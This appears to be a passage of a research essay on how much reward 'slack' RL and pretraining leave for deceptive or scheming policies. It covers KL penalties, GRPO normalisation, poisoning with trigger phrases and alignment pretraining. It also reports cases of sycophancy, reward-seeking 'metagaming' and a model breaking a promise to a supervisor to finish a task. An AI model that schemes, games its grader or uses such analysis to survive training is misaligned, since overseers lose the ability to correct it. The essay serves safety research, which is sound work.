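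The harm depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, much as in the two-policy equation. A grader's mistake that favours deception may therefore have little effect at first if the model rarely triggers it, but if the model already does so often, even a small systematic error could outweigh a reward deficit of 0.001.

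## Training settings that change how much a small difference counts

Longer runs and more episodes let training respond to smaller differences in reward, but the response also depends on settings that developers choose. A strong KL penalty can keep a lower-scoring policy in place however long training lasts. GRPO's reward scaling can have the opposite effect, turning a penalty of a thousandth of a point into a strong training signal.

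### The KL penalty

The KL penalty subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of such training gives an answer x the probability

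π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(x) is the answer's probability under the starting model, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose every honest answer earns the same reward and every deceptive answer earns Δ less. The odds of the deceptive policy then end up at

final odds = starting odds × exp(−Δ/β).

With a deficit of 0.01 and β = 0.05, the factor is 0.82, so a deceptive policy that starts in half of the episodes still appears in 45%. With β = 0.001, the factor is about 0.00005 and the policy almost disappears. More training can't improve on either result, because at that point any further gain in reward would increase the penalty by at least as much.

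| β | Factor for Δ = 0.01 | Factor for Δ = 0.001 | Deficit needed for a fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.0046 |

The last column is 4.6β, so the smallest score deficit that lets training remove a policy grows in proportion to the penalty. At β = 0.04, even ideal training can't make a deceptive policy rare unless that policy fails about 18 more tasks in every hundred.

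*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula and emphasises that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a β of 0.001 can leave effectively one solution. But if two answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model at any β. Without the KL penalty, training would increase the more common answer's lead.

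Pass/fail rewards complicate the formula because they vary within each policy. The formula still holds for average rewards if training can change only how often the model follows each of two distinguishable policies. But a real model can also learn to give more passing answers under either policy. If the deceptive policy starts with a pass rate of 79% and the other with 80%, the ideal result at a very small β is a model whose answers nearly all pass, whichever policy produces them. The factor can't fall below 79/80, or about 0.99, because the deceptive policy improves until it passes about as often as the other.

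Actual training also only approximates the ideal result, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out for Proximal Policy Optimization and GRPO. The reference model may also change during the run. Zhang et al. (2026) update it repeatedly in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. If each round of training reached its ideal result before the next update, the factor would apply again in every round. With a deficit of 0.01 and β = 0.05, 23 rounds would reduce the deceptive share from 50% to 1%.

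A penalty can reduce the data that training needs. According to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), without a penalty, getting within ε of the best possible result takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². With a penalty, a method from 2023 needs a number proportional to 1/(βε). Reducing the error to a tenth then takes ten times as many samples instead of a hundred times as many. But the result that training reaches with fewer samples still includes the lower-scoring policy.

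Published values of the KL penalty coefficient β vary widely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, as an example of a common setting. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses 0.001. *FG-ExPO* (2026) adjusts β to the model's accuracy, lowering it on hard batches and raising it on easy ones, which would leave more slack on the easy ones.

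*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a paper on a model for science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty because the reference model wouldn't fit in memory. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps it because GRPO collapsed without it in an experiment where reward came only at the end of an episode. That experiment sets β to 0.04 but measures divergence from the model that wrote the latest answers. Because that reference changes during training, the penalty slows the policy's change but doesn't permanently limit it. Developers can therefore change the slack in a run for reasons unrelated to small deficits.

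### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a tiny gap in reward can produce a large advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 answers earn the same reward and one earns slightly less, by an amount d. The low answer is 15d/16 below the group's average, and the standard deviation is √15 × d/16. Its advantage is therefore −√15, or about −3.9, whatever the size of d, so an answer that falls short by a thousandth of a point would be penalized as much as one that fails completely.

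In practice, implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation so that they never divide by zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, use 0.0001 when training language models to recommend films, books and music. With that constant, the low answer gets these advantages:

| Gap in reward (d) | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
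| 1 | −3.87 | −0.94 |
| 0.01 | −3.72 | −0.0094 |
| 0.001 | −2.74 | −0.00094 |
| 0.0001 | −0.75 | −0.000094 |

The last column applies to Dr. GRPO, and RLOO gives the same values multiplied by 16/15. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the two methods' advantages always differ by a constant factor of this kind, which a change in the learning rate can cancel.

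Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small gap only if the other answers score almost the same. If eight of the 16 answers are right and eight are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5. A penalty of 0.01 on one of the right answers then lowers its advantage from about 1.00 to 0.98, an effect nearly 200 times smaller than when the penalty is the only difference in the group.

This is why the division can expose a deceptive policy that always incurs a small penalty but not one that succeeds slightly less often. Suppose honest answers pass 80% of the time and deceptive ones 79%. In a group with 15 passes and one failure, the failure gets −3.9 after the division, whichever policy produced it. Deceptive answers fail only slightly more often, so the division enlarges the noise as much as the push against deception.

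Even when a penalty is certain to apply, the difference it makes has to be large compared with the ordinary variation between answers. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a length penalty in a group where every answer is correct. An answer's advantage then depends on how its length compares with the variation in length within the group, and the size of the penalty per token cancels out. In the paper's GRPO runs, the size of the penalty still affected both accuracy and length, perhaps because many groups also contained wrong answers.

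The schemer that writes 50 extra tokens loses 0.00001 of reward for each. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, its extra text is a twentieth of a standard deviation. Suppose that all answers are correct in half of the groups, and that half the answers are correct in each of the other groups. By the episode-count rule, at a deceptive share of 50%, the push against the schemer overtakes the random drift after about 6,000 episodes if rewards are divided by their group's standard deviation, and after about 2 million if they are not.

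A comparison in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that very small penalties can have large effects. One method tested in the paper reduces the reward for correct answers, with a larger penalty for longer ones. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.01. After this training, answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 1,349 tokens and the score was 76.0, compared with 5,788 tokens and 87.2 after standard GRPO. A coefficient twenty times larger shortened the answers only a little more, to 1,265 tokens.

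On AIME 2024, a much harder set of competition problems, the 0.01 penalty reduced the length only from 12,885 tokens to 9,544 and hardly changed the score. Normalisation would produce this pattern, because easy problems more often yield groups of correct answers that differ only in length. But the comparison doesn't include a run with the same penalty and no normalisation, so other causes remain possible.

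The magnification can also make training unstable. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried rewarding each recommended title by the fraction of people who had suggested it. If one list in a group contains a title that one person in 40 suggested, and the other lists contain no suggested titles, that single suggestion counts as much as if all 40 people had suggested the title. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than the group's, let the model keep improving. The researchers call the magnification a worst case because a model whose answer length they controlled trained normally.

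Dividing by the standard deviation has a milder effect when rewards are pass/fail. Bay and Yearick show that a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards under GRPO, and to the square of that standard deviation under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. A group of eight with one failure therefore produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO, but only 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. A one-point deficit on tasks that the model nearly always passes thus counts for more with the division.

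*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares standard GRPO with Dr. GRPO on school mathematics problems, using a model with about a billion parameters. After 80 steps, accuracy was 52.6% in one standard GRPO run, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two Dr. GRPO runs. The difference between the methods is about as large as the variation between random seeds, and accuracy alone doesn't show how either method treats a deficit of 0.001.

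Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens a KL penalty. The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the differences in reward while leaving the penalty unchanged, which has roughly the same effect as halving β. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, runs with both the division and an unusually strong penalty of β = 1 needed about as many successful groups of answers as runs with neither.

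Developers can magnify a chosen penalty even when answers differ in correctness. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each kind of reward separately before adding them. A penalty of 0.01 on one answer in 16 then becomes about −3.7, even if half of the answers are wrong. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) notes that this gives a small but consistent signal, such as a safety violation, a large influence on the update. Separate normalisation works only for behaviour that a grader already scores, so it wouldn't help against a backdoor that no test detects.

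### Length penalties and discarded answers

A length penalty mainly changes how far a schemer that thinks for longer scores below the best policy, rather than the smallest gap in score that a training run can remove. How much the schemer loses depends on the form of the penalty.

*DLER* (2025) describes a simple truncation penalty that gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed length limit. The recipe in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* applies no penalty while an answer stays within a range around the target length, so a schemer might write 1% more tokens without losing reward. *Aryabhata 2* excludes answers that reach the maximum length from the update. The schemer from the earlier table that exceeds the limit in one episode in a thousand has a deficit of 0.001 under the truncation penalty, but no deficit if training ignores those episodes.

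Developers can't simply raise the length penalty until all unnecessary reasoning disappears, because a large penalty can make training discourage correct answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three incorrect answers. After the penalty, the correct answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the incorrect ones receive 0. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it.

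Text that contributes little can also survive a length penalty. Chang and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning comes after it first reaches its final answer. The share was about 40% in a small distilled DeepSeek model, and still between 20% and 28% in five models that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly. Penalizing only this part of the reasoning during training reduced the share to 14%.

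Some of that text may be useful checking, since the first answer to MATH-500 problems differed from the final one about 4% of the time. Still, these results make it plausible that a short passage of scheming could survive a mild length penalty, as *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* predicts, though they don't show that it would survive a longer training run.

Filtering out prompts on which all answers pass or all fail can make smaller deficits detectable, but the model has to generate more answers per step. When rewards are pass/fail, the groups of answers to such prompts teach the model nothing. Bay and Yearick estimate that they make up 44% of groups of eight answers on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. DAPO's sampling method replaces them with groups that contain both passes and failures. Each step would then contain about 1.8 times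 as many informative groups, and a run with the same number of steps could detect a deficit about a quarter smaller.

When a penalty is small but certain, however, filtering by correctness discards the groups in which it stands out most. In the example of the 50 extra tokens, keeping only the evenly split groups raises the number of episodes from about 6,000 to about 4 million. Chang and colleagues favour filtering because it stops normalisation from cancelling the penalty strength the developer chose. Their filtered DAPO runs matched GRPO's 250-step accuracy in 50 steps, but they credit the difference to DAPO's own penalty for overlong answers.

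### Clipping, entropy bonuses and early stopping

Clipping may slightly raise the smallest score deficit that training can remove, mainly when the better policy is rare. A common setting of 0.2 limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% per round. If a single token decided between the policies, one round could raise an honest policy's share from 1% to about 1.2%. The share would then reach 50% after about 22 rounds at that rate, so clipping would delay it only briefly. A small deficit usually produces small updates that clipping doesn't affect, and clipping was rare in the random-reward runs by Chen and colleagues.

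An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more answers, raises the threshold much as a KL penalty does. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) treats the bonus as a KL penalty whose reference model gives every answer the same probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* notes that the bonus has the same exponential effect on differences in reward.

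In the ideal result, the bonus favours a policy that can write more different answers, whatever its starting share. Suppose the bonus has a strength of 0.001, the deceptive policy has twice as many possible answers as the honest one, and reward does not vary among either policy's answers. The bonus then outweighs any reward deficit below about 0.0007. A passage of scheming that could be worded in many ways might therefore gain an advantage from the bonus, even though it adds nothing to the graded result.

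Stopping early also raises the threshold, the smallest deficit that training removes. Halving the length of a run doubles it when rewards are exact, and halving the number of episodes raises it by about 40% when noise is the main obstacle. A developer who stops once the average reward levels off may leave much deceptive behaviour in place, since removing it would hardly raise the average.

The same number of steps can also leave different amounts of slack under different training methods. Chang and colleagues report that GRPO needed 600 steps to shorten answers as much as DAPO did in 50. Li, Jiang and colleagues reduced the noise in their recommendation rewards by scoring each list against everyone's suggestions instead of one randomly chosen person's. Their models then needed 25% to 53% as many steps to match the results they got from 2,000 steps with the noisier reward.

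## Pretraining compared with reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

The estimates so far concern reinforcement learning, which trains a model that has already learned most of what it knows. In 2023, Carlsmith wrote that pretraining "naively" looked to him like a lower-slack stage than reinforcement learning. He didn't argue for this guess, but an obvious argument is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning often gives it a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long.

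### Signals per token and per episode

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* makes this case by comparing how much information each kind of training provides. Training on existing text provides information in proportion to the number of tokens. A policy-gradient method learns from the advantage, which provides a roughly fixed amount of information per episode, however long the answer is. For answers of several thousand tokens, the article estimates that reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token than training on existing text.

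*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) finds a much larger gap because it considers longer answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text. Once it knows how common each token is, the limit falls to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining the limit is probably about 3 bits, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. A pass/fail grade provides at most 1 bit for the whole episode. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per episode, and a millionth of a bit per token for an agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a grade.

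The totals for whole training runs are just as far apart. The essay estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, trained on about 10^13 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million episodes in total.

| Training run | Number of signals | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 10^13 tokens, at 3 bits each | 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 bits |
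| Reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 5.3 million bits |
| Thinking Machines Lab's run on mathematics problems | 320,000 | 320,000 bits |

The first figure is nearly six million times the second. The figures come from different models, and reinforcement-learning runs have since grown, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

These figures are upper limits, and the model may learn much less. A grade provides a full bit only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 99%, it provides about 0.08 bits, because the result is easy to predict. Partial credit could raise the limit, though the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

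### Whether the bits concern the task

A bigger objection is that counting bits treats all information as equally useful. Much of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with succeeding at a task. The essay gives the example of the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. In reinforcement learning, the model learns whether an answer passed, which is nearly always relevant to the task.

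*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of signal and noise. Only some features of an answer affect its reward. Over many answers, the updates for those features add up, while the updates for the rest tend to cancel. A model that learns by copying an example has no reward to distinguish the parts that matter, so it has to learn the wording along with the method. On this view, reinforcement learning provides few bits, but nearly all of them concern the goal. Pretraining provides many more, but the ones about that goal are hard to pick out.

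In one experiment, researchers adjusted just 13 numbers, which together controlled small changes throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained the model on school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while copying worked examples raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. The size of the gain is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure from other researchers' tests. Reinforcement learning still beats copying whichever starting score is right. But copying worked examples resembles pretraining only on a small scale, and a model with no pretraining would almost never have solved a problem.

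*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, gives another reason to distrust the count. He trained a small model on mathematics with three different rewards: pass/fail, a score for each reasoning step, and a score for each token based on how closely the model matched a larger one. With every reward, the smallest set of added weights he tried did about as well as training the whole model. If bits determined how much a model has to change, the denser rewards should have needed more adjustable weights. The pass/fail reward also raised accuracy most, from 37.5% to about 52%, compared with about 43% for the score on every token. The runs lasted 100 steps and were tested on 100 problems, so the exact figures don't mean much.

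A few relevant bits can therefore be more useful than many irrelevant ones. But for slack, the relevant bits are about a small difference between two policies, and a grade provides very little information about that. If the honest policy that passes 80% of tasks and the deceptive one that passes 79% are equally common, each grade provides about 0.73 bits about whether the answer was right, but only about 0.0001 bits about which policy wrote it. Reinforcement learning separates good answers from bad ones well, but nearly everything in a grade is noise for telling these two policies apart.

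A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's could still select against a policy with a fairly small deficit. By the episode-count rule, with the same pass rate, the push against the deceptive policy exceeds random drift when the deficit is above about 0.00035 if the policy is in half of the episodes, or above about 0.0017 if it is in 1% of them. The schemer that sabotages one episode in 10,000 has a deficit of 0.0001, which is below both thresholds.

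### A small difference in prediction

Push and drift can be compared in the same way for pretraining. Suppose a particular word comes next 80% of the time in some kind of sentence. One predictor gives that word a probability of 80%, and a slightly worse one gives it 79%. The model blends the two, with weight p on the worse one, so it gives the word a probability of 0.80 − 0.01p.

Pretraining measures loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Let δ be the extra loss per token of the worse predictor, which here is about 0.0003 nats. When the better predictor has the probabilities right, the push against the worse one overtakes the drift after roughly

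N = 1 / (2δp²)

tokens. The square comes from the shape of the loss, which is nearly flat around the correct probability. A prediction that is wrong by half as much costs only a quarter as much. Once the worse predictor has little weight, the blended prediction is almost right and there is hardly anything left to correct. In reinforcement learning, the lost reward is pΔ, which shrinks only in proportion to the share.

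With a gap of one percentage point in both cases, and 10,000 tokens per episode, the numbers are:

| Share of the worse policy or predictor | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,400 episodes, or 64 million tokens | 6,400 relevant tokens |
| 1% | 160,000 episodes, or 1.6 billion tokens | 16 million relevant tokens |

At a share of 50%, an episode and a relevant token are equally informative. A token takes far less compute, so pretraining provides more information for the same compute as long as enough of its tokens are relevant. To match reinforcement learning, one token in 10,000 must be relevant at a share of 50%, and one in 100 at a share of 1%.

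The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because a real network doesn't blend two fixed predictors. Still, they suggest that both sides of the argument are partly right. Pretraining should be far more sensitive than reinforcement learning to a difference that appears throughout ordinary text, such as a slightly worse grasp of grammar. But reinforcement learning may do better when the difference mainly affects whether a long programming job succeeds, because existing text may contain too few relevant tokens.

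### Far from the best score, yet easy to influence

Pretraining also shows why the distance from the best possible score is a poor guide to slack. Researchers describe how loss falls as models grow with formulas called scaling laws, which they fit to the results of many runs. A common form is

L = E + A/W^α + B/D^β,

where W is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The other two terms are the reducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

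For illustration, let E be 1.7 nats, the model-size term 0.15 and the data term 0.30. The reducible loss is then 0.45 nats per token. The model gives the actual next token a probability of about 12% (a geometric average), compared with 18% for a perfect predictor. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the data term and lowers the reducible loss to 0.30. By this measure pretraining leaves a great deal of slack, and removing it takes very large increases in data and model size.

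Yet a tiny amount of text can change what such a model does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's ordinary training text to try to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more planted documents.

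For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if learning the behaviour lowered the loss on each of those tokens by 10 nats, the average loss over all the text would fall by 0.000016 nats, about 1/28,000 of the reducible loss in the illustration. The model responded to the planted text even though its predictions were still far from perfect.

This supports Carlsmith's guess less than it seems to. The whole effect was limited to a few very distinctive inputs, as with the coding policy that fails on one prompt in a million, and no other text trained the model to do anything else after the trigger phrase. The result therefore doesn't show how pretraining treats a deficit spread thinly over all inputs. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their proportion when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,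 so this kind of sensitivity seems to occur at any stage where a model learns from examples.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar behaviour, a switch from English to German, although the speed varied a lot between runs. This is the closest thing here to a test of whether pretraining removes an unwanted habit, and it suggests that any removal is gradual.

### What a schemer could lose in pretraining

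It isn't obvious what a score deficit in pretraining would mean for a schemer. The model is trained only to predict existing text, whether that text is honest or a lie, so honesty in itself doesn't improve its score.

A model might already have long-term goals of its own and predict well in order to keep them. Its extra reasoning would take computation away from prediction. Carlsmith's rough figure for the computation spent deciding to game training was 0.1% of what is available. If losing that much is like having 0.1% fewer weights, and α is also 0.3, the illustrative model-size term rises by 0.03%, or 0.000045 nats per token.

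That deficit is tiny, but it would apply to nearly every token. By the formula above, the push against the schemer would overtake the drift after about 44,000 tokens at a weight of 50%, and after about 110 million at a weight of 1%. Pretraining runs use trillions of tokens, so pretraining should respond to the deficit if the schemer really had to do the computation on every token. This is the best argument for Carlsmith's guess, but it has the same weakness as his original estimate, because a network that schemes in parallel with its predictions might have no deficit.

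The other possibility is that the model learns to deceive by predicting stories and essays whose characters deceive, including fictional AI systems. A good predictor has to imitate these characters. If 5% of the AI characters in some body of text scheme against their makers, the model with the lowest loss makes AI characters scheme 5% of the time. Less slack in pretraining would bring the model closer to 5%, not zero. Pretraining can, however, set the share from which reinforcement learning starts, and a policy with a large starting share takes much longer to remove.

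### How long pretrained tendencies last

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on text about AI systems changes this starting point. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and gave some of them extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models then had to choose between two actions, one of which was deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise misaligned. The model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and adding documents about good behaviour cut it to 9%.

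All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, perhaps because later training can more easily target behaviour that the model represents clearly. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so it can't show whether the good tendencies would survive that.

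It is also unclear how early a tendency has to begin. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents in the last 1% of pretraining. After fine-tuning, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents ran throughout. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for starting early. They inserted the same short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the documents, either from the beginning or only near the end. On moral dilemmas about AI risk, the early start scored about 4 points higher in a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points higher in a larger model with five times the data. The late start was enough for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

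The early advantage also shrank when the fine-tuning examples didn't match the values from pretraining. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports a similar dependence in one 8-billion-parameter model. Training on helpfulness weakened the model's previously learned compassion for animals, while training on coding left it intact. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites earlier work finding that behaviour from pretraining was harder to remove later than the reverse, and other work finding that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model. Both effects would help a pretrained tendency survive where dropping it would increase the reward little or not at all.

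A weak reason may be enough, however. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when sending out trading ships, even when a cheaper choice would bring more profit. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining on selected text. The model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. On new tasks where they conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

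In the first version, a policy of always following the charter got every example right, so it tied with profit-seeking. In the second, the same policy got 2% of the examples wrong. If each example were an episode worth one point, that would be an average deficit of 0.02 points per episode. This was enough to overturn a preference built up over 190 million tokens. However, the model was copying correct choices, which gives it more information than a reward would. In ordinary conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

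Baines and colleagues also tried GRPO, with a different model and only tasks on which the two policies tied. After imitation training on such tasks, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34% more than a control model did. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models mostly chose profit. Because the policies tied, a reward deficit can't explain this. Perhaps the cheapest option was easier to find by trial and error, but the experiment doesn't settle that. When the model could reason in writing, reinforcement learning reduced its preference for the charter only slightly. The model often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting phrases word for word, and then chose the more profitable option.

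## What trained language models show about small reward differences

The charter experiment fixed the gap between its two policies in advance, at 2% of the examples. Developers usually don't know the gap in their own training runs. A habit that spread may have had a large reward advantage, and one that persisted may not have lowered reward at all. Such cases are evidence about slack only if someone knows roughly how much the habit raised or lowered reward.

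### Habits that graders favoured

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. Most uses of "goblin" came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many as the average response without that personality.

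OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without these words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison could also have measured the size of the reward gap, but OpenAI published only its direction and described the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high". Training clearly amplified a habit that a grader favoured, but it is unknown whether a slight preference would have had the same effect.

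The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only under that prompt, but mentions of goblins without it rose by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's answers later became examples for imitation learning, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Recycling answers could let even a small preference build up. If each new model used a word 50% more often than the last, the word would be more than seven times as common after five models.

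GPT-4o's sycophancy followed a change in the reward itself. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

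OpenAI gives no figure for the gap here either, but a hypothetical example illustrates the effect of such a change. Suppose flattering answers score 0.02 lower than candid ones on the main signal and 0.03 higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery scores 0.01 lower overall. If they make up 60%, it scores 0.01 higher, so training favours flattery as strongly as it favoured candour before. The return of sycophancy therefore suggests that the best-scoring behaviour had changed, and doesn't show how small a reward difference can affect training.

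### Reasoning about the grader

Reinforcement learning can also make a way of thinking more common. *Physics of RL*, an essay that mathematically models how reward-seeking might emerge, cites an appendix to a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper is about anti-scheming training. The essay's author, who worked on the paper, describes the appendix as showing reward-seeking reasoning that emerged without anyone deliberately introducing it.

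In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied the same reinforcement-learning run in more detail. The run was part of o3's training and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming more broadly also rose in capability tests. In one test it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

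Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader also change what it does. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

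An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences in coding style more strongly, while their behavior in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

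Training amplified this behaviour, but neither team measured how much reward it earned. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader can behave exactly like an aligned model in training, so training can't penalise it. That explains why reward-seeking would survive, but not why it grew. In the equations for a mixture of policies, a rare policy doesn't gain on a more common one if both tie for the best score. The growth therefore suggests that reasoning about the grader earned extra reward on some tasks, or accompanied something else that did.

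According to *Physics of RL*, two ways of reasoning might also start training with equal scores, but one might improve faster with practice and could then take over.

One hint that tracking the grader does earn reward comes from an Anthropic finding cited by Højmark and colleagues. When researchers altered the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to suppress its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Such an intervention can disrupt other abilities too, so the drop is at best a rough guide to how much tracking the grader adds to reward.

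A much larger incentive can also strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, beliefs about the grader shifted one feature of that version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew less, from 2 points to 15.

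Later alignment training had mixed effects on o3's metagaming. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, its frequency fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In the test about falsifying logs, training may have removed the reasoning, or the model may have stopped writing it down.

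### Text that no longer helps

A trained model's written reasoning often contains a lot of padding, though it should contain little if training removed everything that didn't contribute to reward. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on such leftovers, discusses an experiment from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge loan applications. They rewarded it for following a simple hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned the rules but rarely mentioned nationality or the other deciding attributes in its reasoning.

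Arditi then made the trained model answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model could evidently do much of the task without writing out its reasoning. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* attributes the drop entirely to the unfamiliar format, but the reasoning may still have contributed some of the 18 to 26 points lost.

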